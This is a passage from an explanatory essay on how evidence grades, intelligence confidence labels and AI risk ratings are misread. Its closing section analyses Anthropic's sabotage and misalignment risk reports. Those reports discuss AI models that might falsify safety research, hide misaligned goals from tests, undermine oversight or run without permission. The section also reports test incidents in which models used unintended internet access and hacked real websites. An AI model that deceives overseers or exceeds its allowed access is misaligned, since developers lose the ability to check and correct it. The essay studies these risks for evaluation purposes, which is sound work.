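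In *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* (2016), Alexander, Brito and colleagues checked 160 such recommendations against the five situations. Only 25 fitted one of them. Of the rest, 73 should have been conditional, 29 were statements of good practice, and 33 rested on evidence that the panels should have rated as moderate or high certainty.

Other audits have had very different results. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) covered US heart and cancer guidelines, whose publishers use their own grading systems. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) covered Irish national guidelines. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* compared guidelines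 for traditional Chinese medicine with guidelines that used GRADE.

| Audit | Guidelines | Strong recommendations on weak evidence | Number that fitted one of the five situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | WHO | 160 | 25 (16%) |
| Yao and colleagues | US heart disease | 232 | 26 (11%) |
| Yao and colleagues | US cancer | 122 | 40 (33%) |
| Chong and colleagues | Irish national | 78 | 55 or 57 (71% or 73%) |
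| *Comprehensive consideration* | Using GRADE | 104 | 91 (88%) |
| *Comprehensive consideration* | Traditional Chinese medicine | 504 | 19 (4%) |

(Chong and colleagues give both 55 and 57 in their paper.)

Some of this spread probably reflects the subject matter. Half of the Irish guidelines covered emergencies, and most of the recommendations that qualified as justified exceptions did so because the situation was life-threatening. But the auditors also had to decide afterwards which situation a panel could have had in mind. None of the Irish guidelines named the situation, so a doctor reading them could not tell whether a panel had made a justified exception or ignored its own evidence grade.

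The basis for a recommendation also seems to affect its strength. When the heart panels had only low-quality evidence, they made strong recommendations 58% of the time if they relied on expert consensus and 38% of the time if they relied on studies.

*A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016) reports interviews with WHO panel members that suggest why they depart from the guidance. The reasons include politics, doubts about the value of conditional recommendations, and confidence in a treatment even though the panel had graded its evidence as low. Some panel members also worried that people would ignore conditional advice. Research cited by Chong and colleagues gives that worry some support, since it shows that users adopt WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones.

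So people who assign labels may choose them partly for their effect on readers. A safety team that expected executives to ignore a warning labelled "moderate" confidence would have a similar reason to label it "high", though there is no evidence of how often that happens. GRADE gives panels some protection against this by grading advice separately from evidence, so they can press for action without changing the evidence grade. That protection is lost when someone passes on only the word "strong" without saying that it describes the advice and not the evidence.

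### Do the grades predict anything?

A certainty grade is useful only if different reviewers would assign the same one and if higher-graded results prove more reliable. The evidence on whether reviewers agree is mixed. The *GRADE Handbook* cites *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) to argue that people with suitable training grade reliably.

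*Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews* found less agreement between two people who independently graded 51 outcomes. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.44 for the overall grade. They agreed well about whether studies were consistent (0.84) but hardly at all about whether results were precise (0.18). Precision is reported as a numerical interval, but graders still have to decide how wide is too wide. Core GRADE's explicit thresholds may help with this, but the test predates them.

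It is harder to test whether the grades predict reliability, because nobody knows the true effect of most treatments. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, used stability instead, because new studies shouldn't change an estimate much if it is close to the truth. Researchers graded 160 bodies of evidence with a slightly modified US version of GRADE, in which the lowest level is "insufficient". Gartlehner and colleagues checked which estimates remained stable as more studies came in, using three definitions of stability.

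A group of 208 experts who produce or use such reviews expected at least 86% of "high" estimates to hold, but only 71% to 76% did. They expected at most 33% of "insufficient" estimates to hold, but 54% did under the strictest definition. The results for "moderate" estimates matched their expectations.

The shortfall for "high" grades could be due to chance. Only 17 bodies of evidence had that grade, so 71% to 76% means that 12 or 13 held. If the true rate were 86%, 13 or fewer would still hold about one time in five. Chance is a less likely explanation for the unexpectedly high rate among "insufficient" grades, where 13 of 24 estimates held. A true rate of 33% would produce at least that many only about 3% of the time. A reader who took "insufficient" to mean "ignore this" would have discarded estimates that held more often than not.

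Gartlehner and colleagues also measured how well the grades separate estimates that hold from those that change. They used the C index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen estimate that held had a higher grade than a randomly chosen one that changed, with ties counting as half. The C index was between 0.56 and 0.58, where 0.50 is no better than chance.

That is a poor result, although a stable estimate isn't necessarily correct. An estimate can stay the same because every new study repeats the same bias, or because few new patients were added. The grades also did better when the researchers compared them with the most favourable values in the experts' ranges, but the researchers chose those values after seeing the results. Even in that comparison, the top and bottom grades differed less than the experts had expected.

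### Too much judgement behind one word?

Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018) argue in *Going from evidence to recommendations* that GRADE looks more objective than it is. A trial can lose one level for poor blinding or for industry funding that raises suspicions of selective reporting, and they see no justification for treating these faults as equally serious. They also find it odd that a badly flawed randomised trial can end up at the same level as a good observational study.

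They also object to the thresholds for raising a level. Unknown differences between patients can hide an effect as easily as inflate it, so they see no reason to distrust small effects more than large ones. Many useful treatments have small effects. In a review of drugs that prevent further heart disease, only 2 of 21 studies found that the drug more than halved the risk. Observational evidence of effects as small as those in the other 19 could not have moved up a level for effect size. Finally, they ask how a doctor should use a grade, since GRADE's developers had not said what minimum level a recommendation needs.

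GRADE's developers do not appear to have answered the paper directly, but they address parts of the criticism elsewhere. In the *GRADE Handbook*, which predates the paper, Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge that the system "does not eliminate the need for judgments", but argue that stating judgements openly lets others dispute them specifically. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt and colleagues defend the thresholds with modelling studies, which suggest that hidden differences between patients are unlikely to explain a doubled risk and very unlikely to explain a fivefold one. *Core GRADE 7* gives a clearer rule about the minimum level, at least for strong recommendations.

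Openness is a convincing defence for readers who see the whole assessment, but less so for someone who receives only the final level. "Low" can describe a good observational study, a set of trials with two serious faults, or a faultless set of trials that was too small. A health minister deciding whether to fund a randomised trial, a better-run trial or a larger one would need to know the reason for the grade.

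## Intelligence confidence levels: confidence mixed up with likelihood

A GRADE level usually concerns an average effect, such as the number of deaths a drug prevents per 1,000 patients. Intelligence analysts more often ask about a single fact or event, such as whether a government has a secret weapons programme. They report how probable it is and, separately, how good their basis for that probability is. Someone looking for a hidden objective in an AI model is in much the same position, because they might estimate a 60% chance after months of careful tests or after one ambiguous probe. An executive would want to know which of these the estimate was based on.

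US intelligence agencies have official terms for both probability and confidence, and readers still mistake one for the other.

### Directive 203

The US rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Analysts who put a probability into words must use one of two equivalent sets of terms:

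| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These words also cause some confusion of their own. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reanalyses research which found that people agreed less on what they mean than such important messages require.

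Under the directive, confidence concerns the basis for a judgement: the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and how well the analysts understand the topic. The directive gives "high confidence" as an example but doesn't list or define the levels. The usual three levels (low, moderate and high) come from the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which produces joint assessments for all the agencies.

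Probability and confidence can vary independently. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) gives the example of a card drawn from a shuffled pack. The chance that it is black is one in two and the chance that it is an ace is one in thirteen, but both estimates are equally well founded. Conversely, an analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because a rigorous study shows an even race, or because they know nothing about the election.

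To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember "high" and "attack" and think an attack is likely. Analysts must instead write something like "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgement because...".

The rule against mixing confidence and likelihood in one sentence came after years of complaints. A 2019 paper from National Intelligence University, released in 2024, describes senior officials' frustration with such sentences. In 2013 the official responsible for integrating the agencies' work told the NIC to separate the two, including in its material for the president's daily briefing, and the 2015 directive extended this to everyone. According to the paper, agencies still disagreed afterward about what should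 determine a confidence level, and they were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most products, which would make the label nearly useless for telling one judgement from another.

### Covid-19 and the missing qualifier

On 26 February 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US Energy Department now considered a laboratory leak the most likely origin of the Covid-19 pandemic. The department had low confidence in that judgement, which the article mentioned but the headline left out. The FBI had already reached the same conclusion with moderate confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural transmission from an infected animal, also with low confidence, while the CIA had not taken a side.

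In January 2025, the CIA assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one, and said that both remained plausible. The *New York Times* headline reported that the agency now favoured the lab-leak theory, but omitted the confidence level. The Associated Press included it in its headline. The CIA's statement combined confidence and likelihood in one sentence, which Directive 203 forbids in analysts' products, though a press statement may not count as one.

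Some people treated these judgements as proof. After the Energy Department news, Senator Tom Cotton, an early supporter of the lab-leak theory, wrote that what mattered was holding China's Communist Party accountable, not being proven right. But an agency can call one explanation more likely than another if it puts the probability at just 51%, and low confidence means that even this estimate has a weak basis.

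The opposite error is to read "low confidence" as "improbable". A reader who does this would think the CIA considered a lab leak unlikely, when it had said the reverse. The same reader would also think the NIC considered a natural origin unlikely, which would mean US intelligence had called both of the main explanations improbable.

The FBI's "moderate" is equally easy to misread, as a sign that the FBI thought a leak more probable than the Energy Department did. The label shows only that the FBI considered its basis for the judgement stronger.

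A judgement can seem very likely and still have low confidence, as a case from 2007 shows. Reports had reached Washington that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote the memoir of Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, who told President George W. Bush that the site was "part of a Syrian weapons program. Of course it is." But Hayden couldn't find the other parts of a weapons programme, such as a plant to extract plutonium, so he gave the judgement low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emptive attack required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike. Both men seem to have understood the label correctly, but an official who heard only that the CIA had "low confidence" in a Syrian weapons programme could easily have thought that the agency doubted it.

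### High confidence about Iraq

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes and expanding some of them. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

Nobody had explained what "high confidence" meant. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that it could have meant a 90% chance that the claim was true, or that most analysts agreed on a chance of about 60%. A president deciding whether to go to war might act differently on those two figures, but there was little discussion at the time of which was right.

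In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the estimate's main judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or weren't supported by it. It also found that the agencies hadn't adequately explained their uncertainties to policymakers. In March 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that almost everything the agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up.

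Britain's Butler review, also published in July 2004, found that the government's public dossier omitted warnings about the limits of the intelligence. Readers may therefore have thought the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was.

Some of the certainty about Iraq came from what analysts already believed. The nuclear claim, in particular, relied on circumstantial evidence that they interpreted in the light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. Bayes' rule shows how this can produce a high probability from weak evidence. The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true:

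new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Take two analysts, with invented numbers. One starts out 90% sure that a weapons programme exists, and the other starts at 50%.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Analyst who started at 90% | Analyst who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (weak) | 95% | 67% |
| 100 (strong) | 99.9% | 99% |

An "almost certain" judgment based on weak evidence mostly reflects what the analyst already believed, whereas prior belief hardly matters when the evidence is strong. A confidence level could show readers how strong the evidence is, but only if analysts ask themselves that question. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was that they "did not rigorously ask themselves how confident they were", rather than that they reached the wrong conclusion.

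The Iraq failure was different in kind from the Covid-19 headlines because the analysts should not have used the label "high confidence". Even a reader who knew exactly what the label meant would have been misled. Interpretability researchers who expect a model to be deceptive could make a similar mistake if they treat an ambiguous feature as confirmation.

### How analysts and other readers interpret the terms

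In principle, a confidence level should affect the width of a reader's estimate but not its centre. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 70%. A reader might take the plausible range to be 65% to 75% if the analyst's confidence is high, and 50% to 90% if it is low.

Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that both intelligence analysts and non-experts consistently mixed up probability and confidence. They ran two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 analysts in the first. The confidence terms affected where people placed their estimates more than how wide they made them, as one would expect if people read a confidence level as a second statement of probability.

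Participants also gave a best estimate and upper and lower limits for "likely" and "unlikely", with short tasks in between. More than half of the non-experts gave inconsistent figures. So did about a quarter of the 41 analysts, even though they write such terms as part of their job. With so few analysts, the true share among them could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 39%.

A natural remedy is to print the definitions next to the judgement. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tested several versions of this with descriptions of three overseas military operations. Some participants read only the verbal terms. Others also received a table that translated the probability terms into percentages, a table whose percentage ranges varied with the confidence level, or a confidence-adjusted range in the text itself. All participants estimated the probabilities and said whether they would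 approve or delay each operation.

The percentages helped people interpret the probability terms, but not the confidence levels. Participants did not correctly adjust the width of their estimates or their decisions about the operations. The samples were fairly large (275 people in the first experiment and 796 in the second), so the results give reason to doubt that a legend would stop people from misreading confidence labels.

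Explaining the source of the analyst's uncertainty worked better. In Duke's third experiment, with 510 participants, it made people's approval of the operation match the confidence level more closely. This fits the experience with GRADE, where a "low" rating can have several causes that call for different responses. An AI company could do the same by writing, for example, "low confidence, because we tested only 16 prompts". Nobody appears to have tested whether that would help executives.

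### How far could the estimate still move?

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the trouble starts with the definition. Agencies' guidelines mention the number of sources, gaps in knowledge, the risk of deception and the strength of the reasoning, without explaining how to combine them on one scale. Some of these factors may not even matter, since a single decisive source can be enough. They propose that analysts report three things separately:

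| Kind of confidence | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| Reliability of available evidence | How much the estimate depends on evidence about this case, rather than on what the analyst already believed |
| Range of reasonable opinion | How far apart the plausible estimates are |
| Responsiveness to new information | How much the estimate could change with further study |

Responsiveness bears directly on whether to decide now or wait. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous flaw. On some common scale, releasing a sound model is worth 10 to the company and the public, releasing a flawed one costs 60, and holding the model back is worth 0. If p is the probability of a flaw, the expected value of releasing it is

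10(1 − p) − 60p = 10 − 70p

At 20% this comes to −4, so the company shouldn't release the model now. It could also spend another month on tests, which would subtract 1 from the result. If the tests are unlikely to change the estimate, the company should skip them and hold the model back.

But suppose there is a 75% chance that the tests will lower the estimate to 5%, and a 25% chance that they will raise it to 65%. The average is still 20%. At 5%, releasing the model is worth 6.5, and at 65% the company would hold it back. Waiting is therefore worth

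0.75 × 6.5 + 0.25 × 0 − 1 ≈ 3.9

The same 20% estimate can justify either an immediate decision or another month of tests. "20%, low confidence" would not be enough to choose between them, because the low confidence might come from a gap that nobody can fill, in which case more tests would not help.

If the company has to decide today, the spread makes no difference. Expected value is linear in p, so an uncertain 20% and a firm 20% give the same expected value. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue on similar grounds that analysts can always condense a range of probabilities into a single, clearer figure. They were discussing the debate in spring 2011 about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Estimates ranged from 30% or 40% up to 95%, and President Obama said he found the discussion confusing.

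The main change before the raid was in how much more anyone could learn. When officials first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to look for other ways to identify its occupants. By the following spring they had run out of feasible methods, and each week of delay gave bin Laden another chance to notice the surveillance or leave. At al-Kibar the evidence was better and the analysts agreed more closely, but the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so the United States had time to keep watching it. Israel destroyed the site in 2007.

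This definition also helps settle which pairs of labels make sense. The National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical to write that an invasion is almost certain and then give that judgement low confidence, yet Hayden said something very similar about al-Kibar.

Both positions are reasonable if they involve different kinds of confidence. An analyst who gives a claim a 95% probability can't also expect further study to overturn it. If the estimate had more than a one-in-ten chance of falling to 50%, the average of the possible future estimates would be below 95%, even if the estimate rose to 100% in every other case. The analyst should already have chosen a lower figure. But an analyst can be 95% sure mainly because of prior beliefs, with little direct evidence, and that was Hayden's position.

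### A test with national security professionals

Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 people at the US National War College in August 2016 to find out whether officials would use these distinctions. Most were mid-career American military officers. About a third came from civilian agencies, and 12% were officers from other countries. The response rate was 88%, which is high for this kind of survey.

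Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. The text also varied at random in whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether they thought further investigation could substantially change their assessment. Participants then rated four statements from 1 to 7, including whether decision-makers should approve the action and whether they should gather more information first.

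All three kinds of confidence affected the answers, although the effect of reliable evidence on approval narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Responsiveness had at least twice as much effect on willingness to wait as on any other answer. The table gives average support for gathering more information:

| | Assessment could change substantially | Assessment unlikely to change |
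|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When the analysts agreed, learning that the assessment could change raised support for waiting by 0.88 points, about half a standard deviation. Disagreement raised support for waiting by 0.70 points when the assessment was unlikely to change, but made hardly any difference when it could change. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible. That is debatable, because waiting doesn't resolve a disagreement if nobody expects to learn anything, although officials may want a consensus before they risk lives.

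A second experiment tested whether people could produce such ratings as well as use them. A thousand people recruited online each made ten political forecasts, such as whether Congress would pass a gun control law that year, and rated all three kinds of confidence on a five-point scale for each forecast. They gave the same rating to all three only 17% of the time, and the differences formed consistent patterns across questions. For example, people thought their answers about the gun control law were especially unlikely to change with more study.

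These results show that people can use the three kinds of confidence when someone spells them out. Participants never saw "low confidence" on its own, so the survey can't show whether separate ratings would lead to better decisions than a single label. The scenarios were also only a paragraph or two long, and Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against treating the size of the effects as realistic. They knew of no real case in which officials had discussed all three kinds together.

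Responsiveness would also be a poor replacement for the existing scale if it kept the old names. Few people would call a forecast of war between the United States and China well founded, but further study might barely change it, so on this measure it would count as "high confidence". An AI company that planned no further tests could likewise truthfully say that its estimate was unlikely to change. Any statement of responsiveness must therefore specify what further work the analysts have in mind. For example, "Another month with full access to the activations could move this estimate from 20% to 5% or 65%" is much harder to misread than "low confidence".

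The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) separates probability from confidence and says that confidence can explain a judgement's "susceptibility" to change. Analysts base each confidence rating on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is. They combine these into one of three levels, so a "low" rating might reflect poor sources or a fast-moving crisis. But a written statement with the rating explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

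## Anthropic's risk ratings, 2025 to 2026

US intelligence analysts have an official table that defines "unlikely". AI companies use much the same vocabulary about their own models without one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a series of ratings of the risk that a model, acting against its developer's wishes, helps to bring about a catastrophe. For example, a model that does AI safety research might falsify the results, so that its successors look safer than they are. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, gave the first rating, and three more followed:

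| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

In April Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but kept its rating at "very low". In August it changed the rating to "low", though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

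### What internal evidence contributed in February

The main question in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 is whether the model has "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that it pursues consistently across many situations. Anthropic claimed that models trained in its usual way are relatively unlikely to have such goals, that its tests found no evidence of them, and that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. It considered none of these claims sufficient alone.

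Interpretability is one of four sources of evidence for the second claim, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of real use and testing by outsiders. Anthropic concluded that the results ruled out dangerous coherent goals "with high but not perfect confidence". Under the third claim, it wrote that it doesn't yet understand its models' internal states well enough to assess a model definitively by studying it in isolation. It compared this with neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in humans.

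These statements are compatible because the high confidence is based on all the evidence together. But someone summarising the second claim in one line could easily write that interpretability had ruled out hidden goals with high confidence.

Anthropic's researchers used internal methods in two main ways. One was an open-ended search of the model's internals, which took "several person-weeks". Anthropic gave separate verbal estimates of how likely such a search was to detect two kinds of problem. It thought it "likely, though not certain" that the search would have caught coherent goals that were active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not think the search likely to catch misbehaviour that appears only in contexts nobody studied.

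The researchers also tried to suppress features that might lead the model to believe it was being tested. They ran most of their important tests with and without this intervention, to see whether good behaviour depended on the model recognising a test. This use of interpretability made the behavioural evidence more trustworthy but did not produce a separate conclusion about the model.

It's possible to get a rough idea of how much the search could have contributed. Take again a reviewer who starts with a 10% suspicion, and suppose that the search never raises false alarms. If it catches a share d of real cases and finds nothing, the remaining suspicion is

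0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9)

Under the intelligence agencies' definition, "likely" means 55% to 80%, so the suspicion would fall to between 4.8% and 2.2%. That is an improvement, but justifying "very low" for a catastrophe would take much more evidence. The search would also add less evidence if it tended to miss the same models as the behavioural tests.

Anthropic published no estimate of this kind, so a reader can't tell how much weight the interpretability evidence carried. It named four things that support its conclusion on most pathways to harm: expectations from before training, alignment findings, safeguards and the limits of the model's capabilities. The alignment findings combine interpretability results with behavioural tests.

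A summary table of eight pathways has no separate entry for it either. In that table, "strong", "moderate" and "weak" describe how much a mitigating factor contributes to Anthropic's assurance. For the pathway in which a model keeps running inside the company without permission, the table lists only two factors, the model's lack of bad intentions ("moderate") and monitoring ("weak"), yet the overall risk is "very low". Part of the explanation is that Anthropic doesn't always list the model's limited capabilities, which it says are central to many of its arguments.

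### Evidence about earlier models

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, which the company considered its best-aligned model so far and also much more capable than its predecessors. The report discussed the possibility that a model could hide its aims by doing nothing noticeable for months. Anthropic found this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, and was "further reassured" by "the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" on recent models, which means investigation that looks inside the model.

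There is little of this evidence, and it supplements other arguments. In this passage it supports a conclusion about earlier models, so it helps the case for Mythos Preview only to the extent that the new model resembles them. Anthropic gave that continuity argument less weight than before because capability had increased more than it did between previous releases.

Short accounts leave out most of this. Anthropic's one-page overview lists alignment assessments among its precautions but doesn't mention interpretability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later quoted Anthropic's conclusion that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Taken alone, the quote sounds as if Anthropic knows that nothing is hidden. But as Redwood explained, Anthropic's argument is that the assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned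 model. Redwood questioned the assessment's reliability but did not consider this critical yet, because models at that level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) had already left the word "very" out of the rating, giving the risk from Opus 4.6 as "low, but not negligible". The headline was based on tests in which the model knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other crimes, but the rating concerned harm that a model causes largely on its own, as the article explained. Anyone who applied the rating to the headline would have thought that Anthropic considered the risk of criminal misuse low.

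Anthropic shortened its own ratings too. The February edition of its company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) rated four threats. Two were "very low but not negligible", one was "very low", and the threat of novel chemical or biological weapons was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Just below, Anthropic summed up the risks as "low for each". This is accurate, since a very low risk is also low, but it omits the uncertainty about the novel weapons.

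### Why "very low" became "low"

The 186-page August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), breaks misalignment risk into parts. Anthropic defined a computation inside the model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Under the definition, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*, such understanding might require interpretability tools that don't exist yet. Anthropic therefore rated an internal property, but much of its evidence comes from the behaviour of earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned models and checks on training.

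Anthropic distinguished misalignment it already knows about from two unknown kinds. Pervasive misalignment shows up across a wide range of inputs, while context-dependent misalignment needs particular circumstances. For each kind, the risk is

R = P × H × U

P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic's claims amount to these ratings:

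| Kind of misalignment | P | H | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (P and H rated together) | | Low |

The first entry is "high" because Anthropic has seen such behaviour. The total covers eight pathways to harm. Anthropic argued separately that this list is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

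Based on these claims, the covered risk was "very low", but Anthropic rated it "low". In a later system card, the document it publishes with a new model, Anthropic explained that the change reflected "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz, models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a later review.

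The incidents are relevant to the rating because many of Anthropic's arguments assume that somebody would have noticed serious misbehaviour. These arguments depend especially on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. The incidents showed that Anthropic could overlook dangerous behaviour for some time, though they didn't show that any model had a hidden goal.

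The rating therefore rose mainly because Anthropic had become less certain. That can be a sound reason to raise it. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 100 if it's wrong. With a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, the overall risk is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000. If the chance of a mistake rises to 10%, the risk becomes about 1 in 900, more than five times as high, even if nobody has seen the model do anything worse. But the word "low" doesn't reveal whether Anthropic had found a more dangerous model or lost some faith in its own reasoning. A company might respond to a more dangerous model by restricting it, and to doubts about its reasoning by improving its tests.

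Mowshowitz raised a simpler objection. Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment as "low". Because risks of this kind add up, the total can't be smaller than any one of them, so it couldn't be rated "very low". Anthropic could reply that "low" covers a range and that the engineered risk is near the bottom of it. The total might then also be very small, but readers can't check this from the labels.

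### What the words multiply to

Numbers have a product, but "low times low" has no fixed meaning. To see how much depends on interpretation, imagine two readers who assign invented values to the same words:

| Word | Strict reader | Looser reader |
|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 80% |
| Somewhat low | 10% | 40% |
| Low | 1% | 20% |
| Very low | 0.1% | 5% |

Count harm as a share of a full catastrophe, and assume that unknown pervasive misalignment would cause all of it unless safeguards intervened. The strict reader then gets

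(0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01) + (0.001 × 1 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0003

and the looser reader gets

(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) + (0.05 × 1 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.09

One reader ends up with a risk of 0.03% and the other with 9%, about 300 times as much. Even the higher estimate uses the lowest figures that the US intelligence agencies allow for "very unlikely" (5%) and "unlikely" (20%).

Presumably nobody at Anthropic would call a 9% risk of catastrophe "very low", so the company must have had smaller values in mind. But a reader who uses the conclusion to work out what the factors mean can't also use the factors to support the conclusion. Mowshowitz noted that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", so the overall rating is partly subjective.

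Anthropic supported its claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with two arguments that it is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Independent arguments can together support a stronger conclusion than any of them supports alone. Suppose a reviewer starts at 50%, and each "unlikely" argument alone would lower the probability to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" argument to 40%. If the arguments are independent, all four together would lower it to about 3%. If they all depend on the same assumption, the probability might stay close to 20%. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities, so the arguments are not fully independent.

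The factors can also depend on one another. Anthropic thought safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that safeguards that had missed such misalignment were unlikely to contain it. For the looser reader, raising the chance that safeguards fail from 40% to 90% would raise that part of the risk from 2% to 4.5%.

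He could use the breakdown to point to the claim he disputed and explain why, which would have been harder if Anthropic had published only the word "low". The breakdown is useful because it shows how the argument is structured, even though the multiplication can't produce a meaningful result until someone defines the words.

### How the August change was reported

Axios' headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), fairly summarized the change in ratings, but read alone it suggests that the danger had grown. The article quoted Anthropic's admission that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its best tests no longer captured gains in capability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called the verbal rating a number, but also quoted Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely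 still support" the old rating.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) said two of the four threats had "moved up in severity". Severity normally means how bad the harm would be, but Anthropic had not said that a catastrophe would be any worse. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) misread the numbering, presenting "Threat Model 1" as catastrophic harms and "Threat Model 2" as smaller hazards. The numbers only distinguish topics, and Anthropic fears that the second autonomy threat, automated research, could lead to humanity losing control of civilisation. Readers of IARC's cancer groups can make a similar mistake, although those numbers do rank the strength of the evidence.

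An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) attributed the decision not to release Model 2 to increased concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. In the line Axios quoted, Anthropic said only that it had no current plans to release the model. Mowshowitz listed danger as one plausible reason, and another was that Anthropic had built the model specifically for internal work. Anyone who used the OECD entry as a precedent would wrongly think that a "low" rating had been enough to stop a release.

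The August report also corrected an earlier rating. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It later discovered that its filters against such misuse had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and decided that the rating should have been "low". Ratings can rarely be checked this way, and one correction is not enough to judge how accurate they are in general. But this mistake came from a false belief about a safeguard, so more evidence about the model itself would not have corrected it.

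### METR's second opinion

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these ratings:

| METR's review | Anthropic's rating | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Agreed |
| Early 2026, misalignment (Opus 4.6) | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026, automated research | Very low | Not adequately supported |
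| October 2026, misalignment | Low | Agreed as a best guess, but found the evidence far from adequate |
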